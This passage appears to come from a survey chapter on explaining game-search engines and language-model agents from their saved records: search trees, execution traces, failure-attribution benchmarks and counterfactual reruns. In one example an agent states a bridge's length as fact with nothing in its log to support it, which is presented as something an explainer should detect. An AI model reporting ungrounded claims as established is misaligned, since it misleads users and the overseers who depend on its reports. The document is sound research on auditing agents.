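The prompts, outputs and tool results that a scaffold records can serve as an explanation without any experiment on the network. A game engine's search tree is a similar record. Several recent systems explain agents using only such records.

### What a search tree can answer

A saved tree contains the visit count and average value of every move the search tried, along with the positions that followed. To explain why the engine played a move, a program can report these numbers and show the best line, which it finds by following the most visited move at each position.

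It is harder to explain why the engine did not play some other move. If the search visited that move many times, the tree usually contains the reply that lowered its average value, and a person can play through the line. If the move had few visits, the tree holds little evidence that it is bad. The search may have visited it so rarely only because the network gave it a low prior.

Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, built an explainer for Ludii, a platform with over 1,400 games, many of them poorly understood. Their search evaluates positions by playing simulated games to the end and uses no knowledge of a game beyond its rules. The explainer uses extra statistics that programmers often collect to strengthen a search. For example, the program can track the best and worst results still possible after a move, so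 it can distinguish a proven win from a move that has only scored well.

Other statistics show how a move's value depends on context. In one position from the game Breakthrough, the chosen move averaged 0.28 across all simulated positions, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the runner-up averaged 0.50. As a reply to the opponent's previous move, however, the chosen move averaged 0.72 and the runner-up 0.48. A user can learn from this that a usually mediocre move was strong because of what the opponent had just played.

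The explanations can also mislead. In one position from Gomoku, where players try to get five in a row, the program gave its chosen move a 55% chance of winning but reported that 95 other moves had higher chances, one of them 100%. The search had made an average of only about 16 passes through each alternative, so many of those estimates probably came from only a few simulated games. Kowalski and colleagues presented six example positions as a proof of concept and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

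### Asking a language model about the tree

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a language model, Llama 3.3, to answer questions in ordinary language. Their test case is FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent crosses slippery ice and may slide in a direction it did not choose. The system works in four steps:

1. The language model identifies the type of question and the position and action it concerns.
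2. A hand-written rule checks whether the saved tree has enough evidence about them.
3. If not, the planner runs more simulations from that position.
4. The language model writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks.

The extra simulations can show that a neglected action was worse. But the agent did not have that evidence when it acted, so the evidence cannot explain why it rejected the action. A careful answer would keep the original tree separate from the simulations added later.

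The researchers tested the system on 21 questions they wrote themselves. The model identified the right position in 20 and the right action in 15, and its answers mentioned all the expected items in 15. Such keyword checks do not detect contradictions. One sample answer says the agent moves left because that move has the highest average value, −0.733, but it gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. If the first figure were right, moving down would be safer than moving left, which has a risk of 58.4%. Lu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and plan a user study.

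### Explaining a whole run from its log

A language-model agent's log, or trace, is the counterpart of a search tree. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that an explanation has to cover the whole run, because success depends on a sequence of decisions. They had GPT-5 read the traces of 50 airline customer-service tasks and mark six kinds of fault, without telling it which runs had succeeded.

The fault most closely associated with failure was losing track of facts established earlier. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. These figures are correlations, and they are rough because only 16 runs had the fault and the percentages imply 31 successes, while the study counts 28. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, perhaps because the successful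 agents attempted more and recovered from their mistakes.

The researchers compared this diagnosis with SHAP, which uses Shapley values to score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP and a similar method work well for a program that sorts job advertisements, where the features are words. To apply SHAP to the agent, the researchers trained a simple formula to predict success from the six fault markers. SHAP then ranked the markers by importance but could not show where a particular run went wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the markers don't record when a fault occurred. Still, it shows that ranking general factors does not replace reading the trace.

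Zhu and colleagues argue more broadly for system-level accountability. They point out that few deployed agents keep detailed records of intermediate states or messages between agents. Logs often omit which memories an agent stored, retrieved or ignored, and in a busy system they may mix events from many users' requests. Zhu and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. Their paper contains no experiments.

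Even a complete log may be too long for a user to read. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn the log into a structured report. Their system splits the user's goal into requirements and checks at every step whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled and whether anything in the log supports treating it that way. A language model proposes the answers with pointers to the log, and ordinary code rejects pointers that do not refer to suitable evidence.

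Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and how long it is. The agent looks up only the opening date but answers both questions. The report would mark the length as ungrounded, because the agent stated it as fact without any evidence in the log.

The researchers processed 548 traces of question-answering agents and had people independently annotate 32 of them. The reports reproduced 82% of the annotated entries, compared with 6% when the same language model filled in the whole report at once. An entry counted as an error if any detail was wrong. Human raters judged that 46% of the explanations the model wrote directly from the log were unfaithful to it.

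The reports matched 90% of the entries for one of the researchers' own agents, but only 64% for an outside agent whose published traces did not show explicit tool calls. Only eight traces came from that agent, so other differences may explain the gap. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can explain only what the log contains. In the bridge example, the log would look the same whether the model remembered the length from training or made it up.

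### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers often need to know which step to fix, not just a summary of what happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts identified these errors by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents. The work took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

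GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the shorter logs, when it read everything at once, it found the step less often than the 19% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, accuracy was close to zero with every method.

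Newer models are better at finding the step that caused a failure, though results depend on the model and prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short logs, finding the exact step in 52.4% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long logs, which averaged 29 steps, finding it in 39.3%. In *DeFA* (2026), three recent open-weight models that read the logs step by step scored between 22% and 27%.

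Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of small models reading the logs. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified the right step in at most 14% of short logs, but a probe identified it in 48%. The researchers conclude that the model contains information missing from its answers. Part of the gap may instead arise because the probes were trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not. The probes also used activations from the model that read the log, so they provide no evidence about why the original agent made the mistake.

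Patterns in the labels can inflate scores. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step as the error was correct 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer-service runs. A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on human judgment. Its 12,326 failures come from inserting errors into successful runs and keeping those that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the insertion can leave clues to the error's location. For one agent, no reasoning appeared after the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

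A failure may also have more than one correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models' low scores largely reflect benchmarks that accept only one answer. Human agreement suggests that the number of plausible explanations depends on the task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators' agreement on the critical step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service runs and 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps.

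### Changing one step and rerunning the agent

A rerun can test a diagnosis without relying on anyone's label. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated shop where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock:

1. A language model reads the log of a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action.
2. The controller restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the new action.
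3. The original agent continues from there, five times.
4. The controller does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one, which serves as a placebo because agents sometimes recover by luck. When the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded, so without the placebo a worthless diagnosis would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

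In one run, the agent paid a customer's refunds correctly but sent an inadequate email. The table shows three attempts to repair it.

| Proposed change | Successes with change | Successes with placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

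Changing the refund broke something that was already correct. The placebo probably did better at step 42 than at step 43 because the agent could still write a new email. The other two changes both helped, although they were nine steps apart. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked at least one of them wrong.

Five reruns give only a rough estimate for a single failure. If an agent succeeds half the time whatever action is substituted, the two success rates will still differ by at least 40 points in about a third of comparisons. Averages over many failures are more reliable. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored +51.3, and there were five failures that no model repaired. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

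Researchers can apply the same test to an agent's inputs. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a list of search results and reruns the agent from that point to measure how much the document mattered. But the combined effect of several changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects. In *VERSE* (2026), inserting two faults into successful runs caused 81% of them to fail, more than either fault did alone.

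Rerunning also requires an environment that the controller can restore. The simulated shop always responds identically to the same actions, and the controller checks every replayed response, but a live website may have changed since the original run. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how randomness and hidden state affect which reconstructed situations are faithful enough to use. The agent is also a source of randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that resampling one decision also resamples every later one, so a different outcome may not come from the decision under study.

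### What the records leave unexplained

A successful repair shows that changing an action would have helped, but not why the agent chose the original one. In 17 of the failures in the simulated shop, the agent never opened an attachment that it needed. Making it open the attachment often fixed the run. The log does not show whether the model overlooked the attachment, judged it irrelevant, or had learned in training to finish quickly. Any reasoning the model wrote down may help, but it can omit causes, as the experiments with misleading hints showed.

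A search tree has a similar limit when its values come from a network. In the games KataGo lost to the ring attack, its tree would have shown a winning chance above 99% for most of its moves. Those values explain why the search chose the moves, but not why the network misjudged the ring. In Ludii, by contrast, the values come from simulated games, so a user who doubts a value can run more of them.

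An invented chess example shows how the two kinds of evidence can be combined. Suppose an engine playing White makes 800 search passes and plays a quiet rook move, and a user asks why it did not capture a pawn with its queen. The rook move had 650 visits and an average value of 0.25, while the capture had 110 visits and an average value of 0.02. The most visited line after the capture brings Black's pieces towards White's king and ends in a position the network values at −0.45. White is still a pawn ahead in that position, so the tree contains no further reason for the low value.

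A researcher now runs the network on that final position and on edited copies. Putting the captured pawn back barely changes the value, but moving White's queen next to its king raises it from −0.45 to 0.15. The researcher then uses activation patching, copying the activations at the king's square from the run with the moved queen into the original run, which raises the value to 0.05. The network's low evaluation therefore depends largely on how far the queen is from the king.

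The full answer for the user is that the engine rejected the pawn because Black could attack while White's queen was too far away to defend. The researcher used the tree to find the attack and to pick one position to study from the hundreds that the search evaluated, then used experiments on the network to explain that position's value. But the capture's average includes about 110 evaluations, so the researcher should also weaken the same mechanism in every forward pass and rerun the search. If the engine then takes the pawn, the explanation has passed a test on the whole agent. If it still rejects the pawn, other positions in the tree contributed reasons that studying this one did not reveal.
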